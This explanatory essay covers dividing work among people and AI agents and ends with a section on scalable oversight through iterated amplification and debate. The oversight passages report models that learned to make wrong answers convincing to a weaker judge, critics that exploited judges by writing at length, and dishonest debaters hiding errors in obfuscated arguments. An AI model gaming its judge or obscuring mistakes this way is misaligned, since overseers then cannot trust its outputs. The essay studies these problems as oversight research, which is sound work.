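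Researchers then turned to skilled freelancers. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) used software to lead designers, animators and other experts through linked tasks, with a planned handoff between each. The teams made design prototypes, a course and an animated film, and the paper reports that they needed half the working time of self-managed teams. A fixed sequence can therefore be faster than free collaboration on fairly complex work, at least when experts have substantial tasks and the handoffs are well planned.

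Some of the same researchers later found a limit to this. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six online teams that followed fixed plans to build websites. The plans helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing course when they needed to. The notes in 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* add that because each person could complete a step alone, workers tended to think about their own step rather than the final product.

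*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that the group's earlier teams kept failing in pilots of more open-ended projects because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. The researchers compared the fixed sequences to an assembly line and replaced them with a structure closer to a company's. Software still hired freelancers, in a median of about 14 minutes, but it put them into named roles in teams with leaders. Anyone could propose a change to the tasks, roles or hierarchy, and the person one level up decided whether to accept it.

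Three outside clients used this system to make an app that lets ambulance crews report injuries to a hospital, a storytelling card game, and a website for planning workshops. Each had six weeks, all three finished, and expert reviewers rated the products acceptable. Across the three projects, 93 freelancers worked 3,261 hours on 639 tasks, at a total cost of about $89,000.

They also made 566 changes to their plans, or almost one for every task. When users tried the ambulance app, for example, it turned out to need a new design for severe injuries, which added 15 tasks. Plans changed even for work that looks ideal to divide. The makers of the card game had hired 12 poets to write a short, self-contained verse for each card, but then wanted the verses to have a consistent tone, so they hired another poet to review them all and produce an integrated set.

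Team leaders proposed 68 percent of the changes, so most of the replanning came from people who followed a large part of the project. The typical task lasted three hours, about 18 times as long as a turn in the relay, and the average freelancer worked about 35 hours. Although the software made it possible to hire someone new for every task, clients tended to rehire people who already knew the project.

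The study had no comparison group, and Valentine and colleagues claim only to have shown that such organisations can do this kind of work. A conventional team might have done it faster or more cheaply. The failed pilots are informative all the same, because the researchers had invented the fixed-sequence teams and had every reason to make them succeed. They got open-ended work out of strangers only by restoring managers, longer tasks and continual discussion. (Other researchers have since adapted crowd workflows for AI workers, and *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to compare the two.)

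### Which problems split well

The prime test was a good piece to hand over because one sentence describes it, anyone can check it against a list of known primes, and whoever writes it won't discover that the program needed something else. Proofreading a paragraph is similar, except that Soylent had to pay a third group of workers to do the checking. A bug is a bad piece to hand over because a player who could say which part of the program to examine would already have done most of the work. Deciding whether a review is favourable is also a bad piece to hand over if the answer depends on the effect of a whole paragraph.

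The difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to how well it splits. A mathematical puzzle may need an idea that few people would have, but once someone has it, the rest may divide into several routine programs. Yet capable adults working in a tree took twelve times as long as one person to answer ordinary reading questions. The size of the pieces also matters. Flash organisations show that people can divide quite open-ended projects into tasks of a few hours if they can keep changing the plan, but that isn't evidence that they could do it in ten-minute turns.

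This suggests that the toolmaker could give a stranger one part of the drill analysis, such as recording the prices of twelve named drills at eight named shops. It could also pay two strangers and compare their tables. But someone would first have to choose the drills and shops, and be available if one of the strangers noticed that a ninth shop sells more drills than the other eight combined. In the relay, the person who worked out that a program needed a fast prime test had ten minutes and then left. The leaders in the flash organisations had up to six weeks, and they spent much of that time revising how the work was divided.

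## Do AI agents do better when the work is split among them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, often with tools such as a web browser. The effect of splitting up a task is much easier to test with agents than with people, because a developer can run the same task hundreds of times with one agent and with several. Copies of a model have the same skills, cost the same per hour in a broad job as in a narrow one, and don't get bored, so if a team of copies does worse than a single copy, splitting the work is probably the reason.

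Given the same amount of computing, one agent usually answers short questions at least as well as a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and send each other messages. Splitting the work can give better results on long tasks, where a lone agent makes more mistakes as the text it has to keep track of grows. For that to work, the agents have to pass on nearly everything that matters, and somebody usually has to design the split well.

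### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success for splitting came on a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER that got every move right (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). For each move, it used fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, then returned the next move and the resulting position.

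A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 would almost certainly slip somewhere in a million moves. MAKER therefore asked several copies for each move and accepted an answer only once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

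With *p* = 0.999, a small increase in the required lead makes an enormous difference.

| Lead required | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER accepted an answer only once it led by three votes, and for most moves the first three answers agreed. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

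This voting is cheap because the steps are very small. If each copy did 1,000 moves at a time, two copies would agree only if all 1,000 moves matched. With copies that are right 99 percent of the time, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that the whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per copy. De Prony's office also checked for agreement, by having two groups calculate every logarithm separately and compare their sheets.

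Voting helps only if the copies make different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got none of them wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away answers that were very long or in the wrong format reduced these shared mistakes. Where a model is wrong more often than right, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If every copy overlooks the discount chains in the drill analysis, they'll all agree on a bad list of competitors.

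The main limitation is that the copies never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. One well-known strategy is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, make the only other legal move, and repeat. Meyerson and colleagues put a strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out clear instructions, separately from whether they could devise a strategy. The position of the disks also contains everything the next copy needs to know. MAKER is therefore like de Prony's third section, whose workers continued a table from its last row without knowing what a logarithm was.

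A single agent with the right tools could also write a short program that prints all the moves. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to study reliability over many steps. They also had agents split problems themselves, voting on how to do it, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But they leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or would take too much computing to split.

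### Short questions

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Whatever one agent writes to the next depends on what it has read, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the original text did. In the notation of information theory,

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

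where *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the full text, *M* is the message, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text can therefore do at least as well as any team that works from messages.

They tested this on questions that require linking several facts, such as finding where the director of a certain film was born. With each of four models, they gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. (A token is a piece of text, typically a little shorter than a word.) The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged across the models and two sets of questions.

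| Arrangement | Limit of 1,000 tokens | Limit of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Steps done one after another by different agents | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parts done at the same time by different agents | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Whole question given to agents with different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several agents answer, and a judge picks one | 33.3% | 42.0% |

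With the higher limit, teams whose members all work on the whole question nearly catch up with the single agent. The two that divide the question stay about three or four points behind. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even did better on the harder questions when two copies debated than when one worked alone. So the paper's title fits dividing a question better than it fits using several agents. (Teams were ahead with a limit of only 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say that the models then hardly reasoned at all.)

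The researchers also compared the errors of a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of a sequence of copies. Among the harder questions, the single copy answered 124 correctly that the sequence got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other names. This sometimes helped it find an answer the single copy had missed, but more often the sequence drifted away from the question. In 23 cases it found the right answer along the way but didn't give it at the end.

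The theoretical result assumes that an agent uses everything it reads, and Tran and Kiela tested what happens when that is harder to do. When they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones, the sequence of agents did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic only narrowed the single agent's lead. The tests used short text questions, without tools or long documents, so they are weak evidence about work that takes hours.

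### Who designs the split?

If a bad split can make the result worse, software might be able to find a better one. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design their own teams of agents against a very simple method, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer. The tests covered graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, repairing software and searching a large collection of documents.

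The simple method usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exceptions were mostly in advanced mathematics, where the two strongest models gained from working in teams. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the teams barely divided the work. In one system, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately in over 90 percent of cases. Another system produced 14 final designs, and half of them amounted to the simple method at a higher cost, running one prompt three times and combining the answers.

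Since these tests might not have suited teams, Jwalapuram and colleagues made one that did. Each of its 588 problems gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of what various investors bought and sold. The task is to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit, and then which of them was first or last. The calculation for each investor doesn't depend on the others' trades and doesn't need most of the price table.

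The researchers then designed a team by hand. One agent read the question and identified the investors. For each investor, another agent looked up the relevant prices and a third did the calculation. Ordinary program code passed the work along and compared the results.

| Model | Asked five times, most common answer | Team designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% |
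| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |

With GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from 43 percent to 3.5 percent, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. The best automatic design raised GPT-5's score by 6 points and cost nearly twice as much as the simple method. GPT-4o barely improved because it kept making mistakes when looking up prices and calculating, even on its small part of the problem.

This is strong evidence that a good split can help a great deal, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The team's designers had also created the problems, so they knew exactly where to divide them. They could also use one design 588 times, as a firm spreads the cost of setting up an assembly line over many cases. Some of the improvement may have come from using code for the final comparison, which a single agent with access to code could also do.

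### When agents have to talk

Two agents may need to talk because each knows something the other doesn't. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much splitting information this way lowers performance, using 32 puzzles, most of them easy for a single agent. In one, each of two agents sees about half the squares of a maze, and they have to agree on a route. Sun and colleagues paired each of eleven models with an identical copy of itself, then compared the pairs with a single copy that saw the complete puzzle and with a single copy that received both halves separately and had to combine them.

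| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes and other spatial problems | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Family trees and other networks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Schedules and other problems with constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A single agent had little trouble combining the halves, so at least 80 percent of the loss came from having two agents combine them through conversation.

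Sun and colleagues trace this loss through four stages of the conversation. An agent may assert something that neither agent has seen, for example that a square is open when it is a wall. It may fail to ask about a square that only its partner can see. The two may propose a route without first combining what they know into one map. Finally, the partner may accept the route without retracing it. Most failed conversations went wrong at two or more of these stages.

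Sun and colleagues recovered about 38 percent of the lost score (with an uncertainty range of roughly 24 to 52 percent) by telling the agents to say where each fact came from, ask a specific question, write out the combined information and recompute the answer before accepting it. The average conversation also fell from 18 turns to 16, though the messages were longer. As with the I-PASS handoffs in hospitals, it seems that agents could easily have passed on or asked for some of the missing information.

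The weakest models lost about half their score when they worked in pairs, while GPT-5, the strongest, fell only from 0.99 alone to 0.93 in a pair. The experiment measured how much scores fall when information is divided between two agents that could each have used all of it, so it doesn't show whether a pair would do better than a single agent on a problem too large for one.

Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued failures more broadly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, and their data cover 1,642 records of agents at work in seven multi-agent systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the three groups of failures as poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. For example, agents ignore the assigned task, don't ask about an ambiguous instruction, withhold information or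 stop too early. Cemri and colleagues thought better models alone wouldn't prevent all of these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that even organisations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.

The catalogue doesn't compare teams with single agents, and a single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early. Some of the failures also depend on how the team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents with separate private information don't lose a shared conversation history, but they have other problems, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

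Poor checking remains a problem with somewhat newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved faulty work in 66 percent of the failed runs and 14 percent of the successful ones. This gap was larger than for any other kind of failure with all three models tested.

### Where splitting starts to pay

Anchan and Sen (2026) argue in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that MAKER and the experiments with short questions, which seem to contradict each other, mostly concern different conditions. Tran and Kiela's theory assumes that an agent uses a long text as effectively as a short one. MAKER hands over the complete position, so its handoffs lose almost no information. Real agents usually make more mistakes as their text gets longer and lose some information in handoffs. Whether to split a task depends on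 which of these problems would do more harm.

Anchan and Sen compare them by loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, because losses at successive steps add up. A small loss is close to the chance of failure, so a loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2 percent chance of failing.

Suppose that each step adds *a* tokens to the text, and that each extra token increases the loss at a step by λ. At step *t*, a lone agent is carrying (*t* − 1) · *a* more tokens than at the start. Over *L* steps, this adds up to an extra loss of λ · *a* · *L*(*L* − 1)/2. With a fresh agent for every step the text stays short, but there are *L* − 1 handoffs. Each handoff loses *h*, plus a further λ · *s* because the new agent has to read a note of *s* tokens. The fresh agents do better when

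*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*a*).

In this simple model, the lone agent's extra loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length, while the losses from handoffs grow only in proportion to the length. So if longer text does any harm, splitting always works better once the task is long enough. If longer text does no harm, λ is zero and the lone agent always does at least as well, which is Tran and Kiela's result.

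Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger of bank transactions. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a handoff note has 300, *h* is 0.02 and λ is 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and fresh agents do better from 22. But one transaction per agent isn't the best split, because it involves so many handoffs. On a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is about

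√(2*h* / (λ*a*)) ≈ 4.5.

The formula also shows how reliable MAKER's handoffs had to be. If each handoff had a one-in-100,000 chance of losing something essential, MAKER would have had less than a one-in-20,000 chance of completing more than a million of them without a loss, however well the voting worked. MAKER could meet this standard because a short list completely describes the position of 20 disks, whereas no such list exists for a half-finished market analysis.

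### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea by giving computer-generated ledgers to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model set to a low level of reasoning. The model had to keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and other transactions. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number. For example, to release money that the bank had put on hold, the model had to use the amount from up to twelve steps earlier.

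The researchers compared a single agent, which worked through each ledger in one growing conversation, with a series of agents that each handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the latest transactions. As the single agent's conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its failure rate rose from about 3 percent per step to 71 percent. To estimate the loss from handoffs, the researchers used separate ledgers and had the same agent continue once with its full history and once from a note. From these measurements, they predicted that the series would do better than the single agent from 10 transactions onward.

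| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Series, predicted | Series, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

(The percentages are the share of 100 ledgers with every step right, leaving out fees, which depend on the balance and so come out wrong after any earlier mistake.) The series did better at every length, and the predictions were off by at most 9 percentage points. Splitting the work can also reduce the amount of text to be read. At 100 transactions, the series read only a tenth as much as the lone agent, which reread its whole history at every step.

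The figures for the series are the real test, because the predictions for the single agent rely on measurements from the same runs they predict. Even for the series, the researchers settled the details of the analysis after finishing all the runs. Their estimate of the loss from handoffs is very imprecise, with a range that includes zero. Since the shortest ledger had 20 transactions, nobody has yet observed the crossover near 10. The experiment gives good support for the general idea that accumulated text can make splitting worthwhile, but weaker support for the exact formula.

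A different test of the same model shows how much the task matters. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before an arithmetic problem, and the model got the number right about as often as without it. But it increasingly failed to give the answer in the format requested at the beginning of the prompt. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might fix this with less computation than adding another agent.

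A single agent can also get a fresh start by writing itself a summary, clearing the rest of its text and continuing. In Anchan and Sen's model, this is the same as handing the work to a copy, with the same loss of information. The improvement in the ledger experiment comes from shortening the text, not from adding agents.

### More agents on the same step

A proof by Tang and colleagues is often cited in favour of splitting, but it concerns a different use of agents. According to Anchan and Sen, Tang and colleagues showed that the advantage of several agents over one grows with both the depth of a task (the number of steps) and its width (in effect, how much an agent has to get right at once within a step).

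In their model, several agents independently attempt every step, and a selector tries to pick a correct answer. Suppose one agent gets a step right 95 percent of the time. With three agents, at least one is almost always right, and if the selector finds the right answer 99 percent of the time, the team succeeds at about 99 percent of steps. Over 10 steps, the single agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and the team 90 percent. Over 100 steps, the figures are 0.6 percent and 36 percent, so the team is about 60 times as likely to succeed. Extra width makes each step harder for a single agent, so having others try it too helps more.

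All of this follows from the assumptions, but the agents in the model don't divide up the work or hand anything over. The team makes three attempts at each step, which uses at least three times the computing. As with MAKER, the advantage also depends on the agents making different mistakes. The proof supports checking work by repeating it, but gives little evidence about whether an agent can do one part of an analysis without knowing the rest.

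### What AI companies do

AI companies have mostly used parallel agents for searching. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent plans the search and sends out other agents, which each read separately and return a summary. The company reported that this team did 90 percent better than a single agent on its internal test. It said such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. As Tran and Kiela note, Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to the extra computing.

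The crossover formula helps explain why search suits this arrangement. Web pages are long, but a researcher may need only a little from each. If each step in the ledger example added 4,000 tokens instead of 400, fresh agents would do better from 3 steps onward instead of 22, provided the summaries lost no more than before. In the drill analysis, separate agents could read the websites of a dozen retailers and return only the prices. But they would still need to tell the agent that chose the retailers if a website mentioned a large competitor.

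Companies were more cautious about dividing up the writing of a program. Anthropic said in the same description that most coding had fewer parts that agents could truly work on in parallel. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, argued against parallel agents that month. It imagined one agent making the background for a simple game about a flying bird while another made the bird. Both could do as they were asked and still choose styles that didn't match. Cognition recommended having one continuous agent make all the decisions, and summarising its history when it became too long. In January 2026, according to Jwalapuram and colleagues, Anthropic advised using several agents where they could keep irrelevant text apart, work in parallel or specialise.

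By early 2026, some companies were running large teams of coding agents too. The software company Cursor first let agents of equal status choose their own tasks and coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent so much time waiting for one another. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out, which worked better. As in the flash organisations, the planners kept looking at the whole project.

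Around the same time, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler of about 100,000 lines for nearly $20,000. This went well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could work on a different one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that different agents would find bugs in different places. Good tests let the agents split the work, but a person had to notice that the split had stopped working and find a new one.

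### As single agents improve

Nearly all of these experiments used models that are now old or were already small. MAKER and the ledger test used small models, though MAKER shows that even a weak model can be enough for tiny, well-defined steps. Tran and Kiela used Gemini 2.5 and open models from 2025, and the strongest models tested by Sun and colleagues and by Jwalapuram and colleagues are also from that year. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best agents perform at the end of 2026.

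Single agents can now work reliably for much longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites measurements from early 2025 in which the best models almost always completed tasks that take a skilled person under four minutes, but completed fewer than 10 percent of those that take more than about four hours. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. This should make splitting less necessary, but better models may also write better handoff notes. In the ledger example, these two improvements move the crossover in opposite directions.

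| Harm from longer text | Loss at each handoff | Splitting does better from |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | As in the example | 22 steps |
| One tenth | As in the example | 202 steps |
| As in the example | One tenth | 4 steps |
| One tenth | One tenth | 22 steps |

If both losses fall equally, the crossover stays where it is, although both a single agent and a team succeed more often. No experiment described here measures both losses for the newest models. A 2025 study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, which Tran and Kiela cite, found that given equal computing, the benefits of teams tend to shrink or reverse as models improve. That suggests single agents were improving faster than handoffs. But on the investors' problems, the hand-designed team helped GPT-5 far more than it helped the weaker models, because each agent has to be good enough to do its own part.

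As agents become able to work reliably for longer, people also give them longer tasks. Someone who once asked an agent for a single report may now give it a project that takes weeks, which can again be long enough that splitting it helps. But each agent can then take a much larger part. In the table row where only the harm from longer text falls, the best share for each agent on a long task rises from about 4 or 5 steps to 14.

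## Can AI be overseen by splitting its work into pieces people can check?

An AI agent that works on a project for weeks produces more than its users can read carefully, and some of it may be too hard for them to judge. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. One proposed answer is to split the work into pieces small enough for a person to check. People might then be able to supervise work they couldn't judge as a whole.

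Developers train a model partly by rewarding good answers, so somebody has to recognise a good answer. It could take ten years to find out whether a plan for a city's transit system is good. Developers could reward something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but the model might then learn to manipulate the users. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this problem called iterated amplification.

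### A question tree

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, has a copy of the model answer each one, and combines the answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with copies of the improved model. At first the copies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, its copies can help the person answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

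Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for choosing between two transit designs. Part of it looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers would each serve well or badly?
    - How many people would use it, and how many could it carry?
    - How often would it be delayed or out of service?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What did similar projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
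    - What would maintenance cost over the years?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Suppose the copies report that the first design would cost $500 million more but carry 40,000 more passengers a day. The person has to decide whether the extra passengers are worth the money, which is partly a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such judgments along with the facts. The branches also aren't fully independent. If the copy that forecasts passenger numbers assumes a $2 fare, and the costs turn out to require a $4 fare, somebody higher up has to notice the mismatch and ask for a new forecast.

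The tree doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, the model can still learn from them. After training, developers discard the tree, and the finished model may solve the problem as a whole, in a completely different way.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 60, one can ask where it is after 30, then where another 30 would take it from there. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. A program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems.

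A later project used real texts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues summarised whole books in 2021 by splitting them into pieces, because their version of GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Today's models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need to split the task.

### Arguing about one branch

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, which avoids going through the whole tree. Two models argue for different answers, each trying to convince a human judge. They follow a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle.

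One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model called Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, and Alice has wrongly counted 91, which is 7 × 13. Asked about each half of the range, Alice claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. Bob, the other model, points out that the second figure is wrong. Alice then splits 51 to 100 in the same way, Bob again picks the half with the mistake, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check only a few sums and whether 91 is prime. With a billion numbers, this would take about 30 rounds.

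The same approach could work for a long computer program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical critic who says that one function gives a wrong result. The argument narrows to a library the function uses, and then to which version of that library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

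In theory, the judge may have very little to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a calculation with about a million logical operations, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits. One debater writes out every intermediate result, and the second points to one that doesn't follow. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater always finds the mistake.

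### Splitting the work or splitting the judgment

In a debate, a model can write its answer as a whole, whereas other schemes split the work itself. Irving and colleagues want safe systems to be able to compete with unsafe ones, so they stress that debate doesn't restrict how the models work.

| Scheme | Who does the work | What people or programs split |
|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition and HCH | Many workers, each with little time | The work |
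| Iterated amplification | Many copies in training, one model afterwards | The work that produces the training answers |
| Debate | One model, with another as critic | The judgment of the answer |
| Step-by-step supervision | One model | The judgment, step by step |

Firms' reluctance to run analysis as an assembly line is most directly evidence about splitting the work, since firms do judge work in pieces. A manager might ask an analyst who did a whole analysis to defend one doubtful figure in a drill report, which is similar to judging a debate. But judging also requires context. Ought found that people who saw one step of an argument overlooked missing evidence.

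Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, gives the judge more context by letting them read everything before each step of a model's reasoning that they rate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared automatic graders trained this way with graders trained only on the outcomes of mathematical solutions. The grader trained on individual steps was significantly better at picking the best of 500 solutions to a problem.

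Mathematics suits this method because each step is right or wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by agents often lacks right-or-wrong labels. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that automatic step graders can also be biased and that a model can learn to exploit them, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is harder to fool. Where such a check exists, people may not need to label the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to judge both the steps and the final answer. The model was rewarded only for judging the answer correctly, but its judgment of the steps improved too.

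*MONA* (2025) applies step-by-step supervision to agents that act over many steps. It rewards an action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but not for what actually happens later. This removes the incentive to learn a long, hidden trick whose benefit comes at the end, but it also leaves little incentive to learn a good plan whose early steps the overseer doesn't see as useful.

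### Mistakes that nobody can find

A debater may know that an opponent's answer is wrong without being able to say where. The opponent can divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither debater can tell which one is false. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater can exploit it because the judge will see no specific mistake.

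Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem with prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. If Alice has hidden it so well that neither of them can locate it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of the subclaims, and Alice can't show which probability is unreasonable.

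An honest Alice can also lose this way if her argument is unstable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims would change the conclusion. The method therefore requires stable arguments. It rejects unstable ones even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem's definition of stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show what stability costs with an example from social science. Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers support it, and the judge will accept a majority. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice has misrepresented. Bob picks a paper at random from those that Alice counts as supporting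 the claim, and has at least this chance of finding a false one:

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Sixteen such picks would expose the lie about 99 percent of the time, however many papers there are. But suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If just one of those 50 doesn't, the majority could be reversed, so Bob would have to check them all. In the new method, Bob can object that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

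The number of checks needed multiplies when each subclaim needs its own argument. With three levels like the first example, one pass down the tree catches a lie at least one time in 64, and about 290 passes would catch it 99 percent of the time. If every claim depended on 99 others, the full tree would have 970,299 claims at the bottom, so these passes would take far less work than checking every claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers.

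The results are much less encouraging for a chain in which every step has to be right, as in Kremer's model. If one of 100 essential steps is wrong, checking one step at random finds the mistake one time in 100. The drill analysis may be like this if leaving out the discount chains is enough to reverse the recommendation. Alice would have to find separate evidence for the recommendation, such as sales figures and a trial in a few shops, so that it no longer depends on one list of competitors.

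All these methods also require someone to know how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the main question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single model that proves its work, leaves open how a person can verify a task without a description of how to do it.

### Recent tests of debate

Until 2026, there was little evidence that training with debate could keep a model from exploiting its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to make wrong answers convincing, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent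 without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit kept the critic from making more complicated points.

A good critic doesn't always help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges often summarised the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. A single criticism provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

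*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single AI adviser didn't help. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which partly explains the low starting point, but 57.6 percent is still not much better than guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed.

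These experiments show that criticism can help a weaker judge. They provide much less evidence about splitting up work, because the debates were short and usually concerned the whole answer. None tested the long process of breaking claims into smaller and smaller subclaims that the theory relies on.

### Putting the pieces back together

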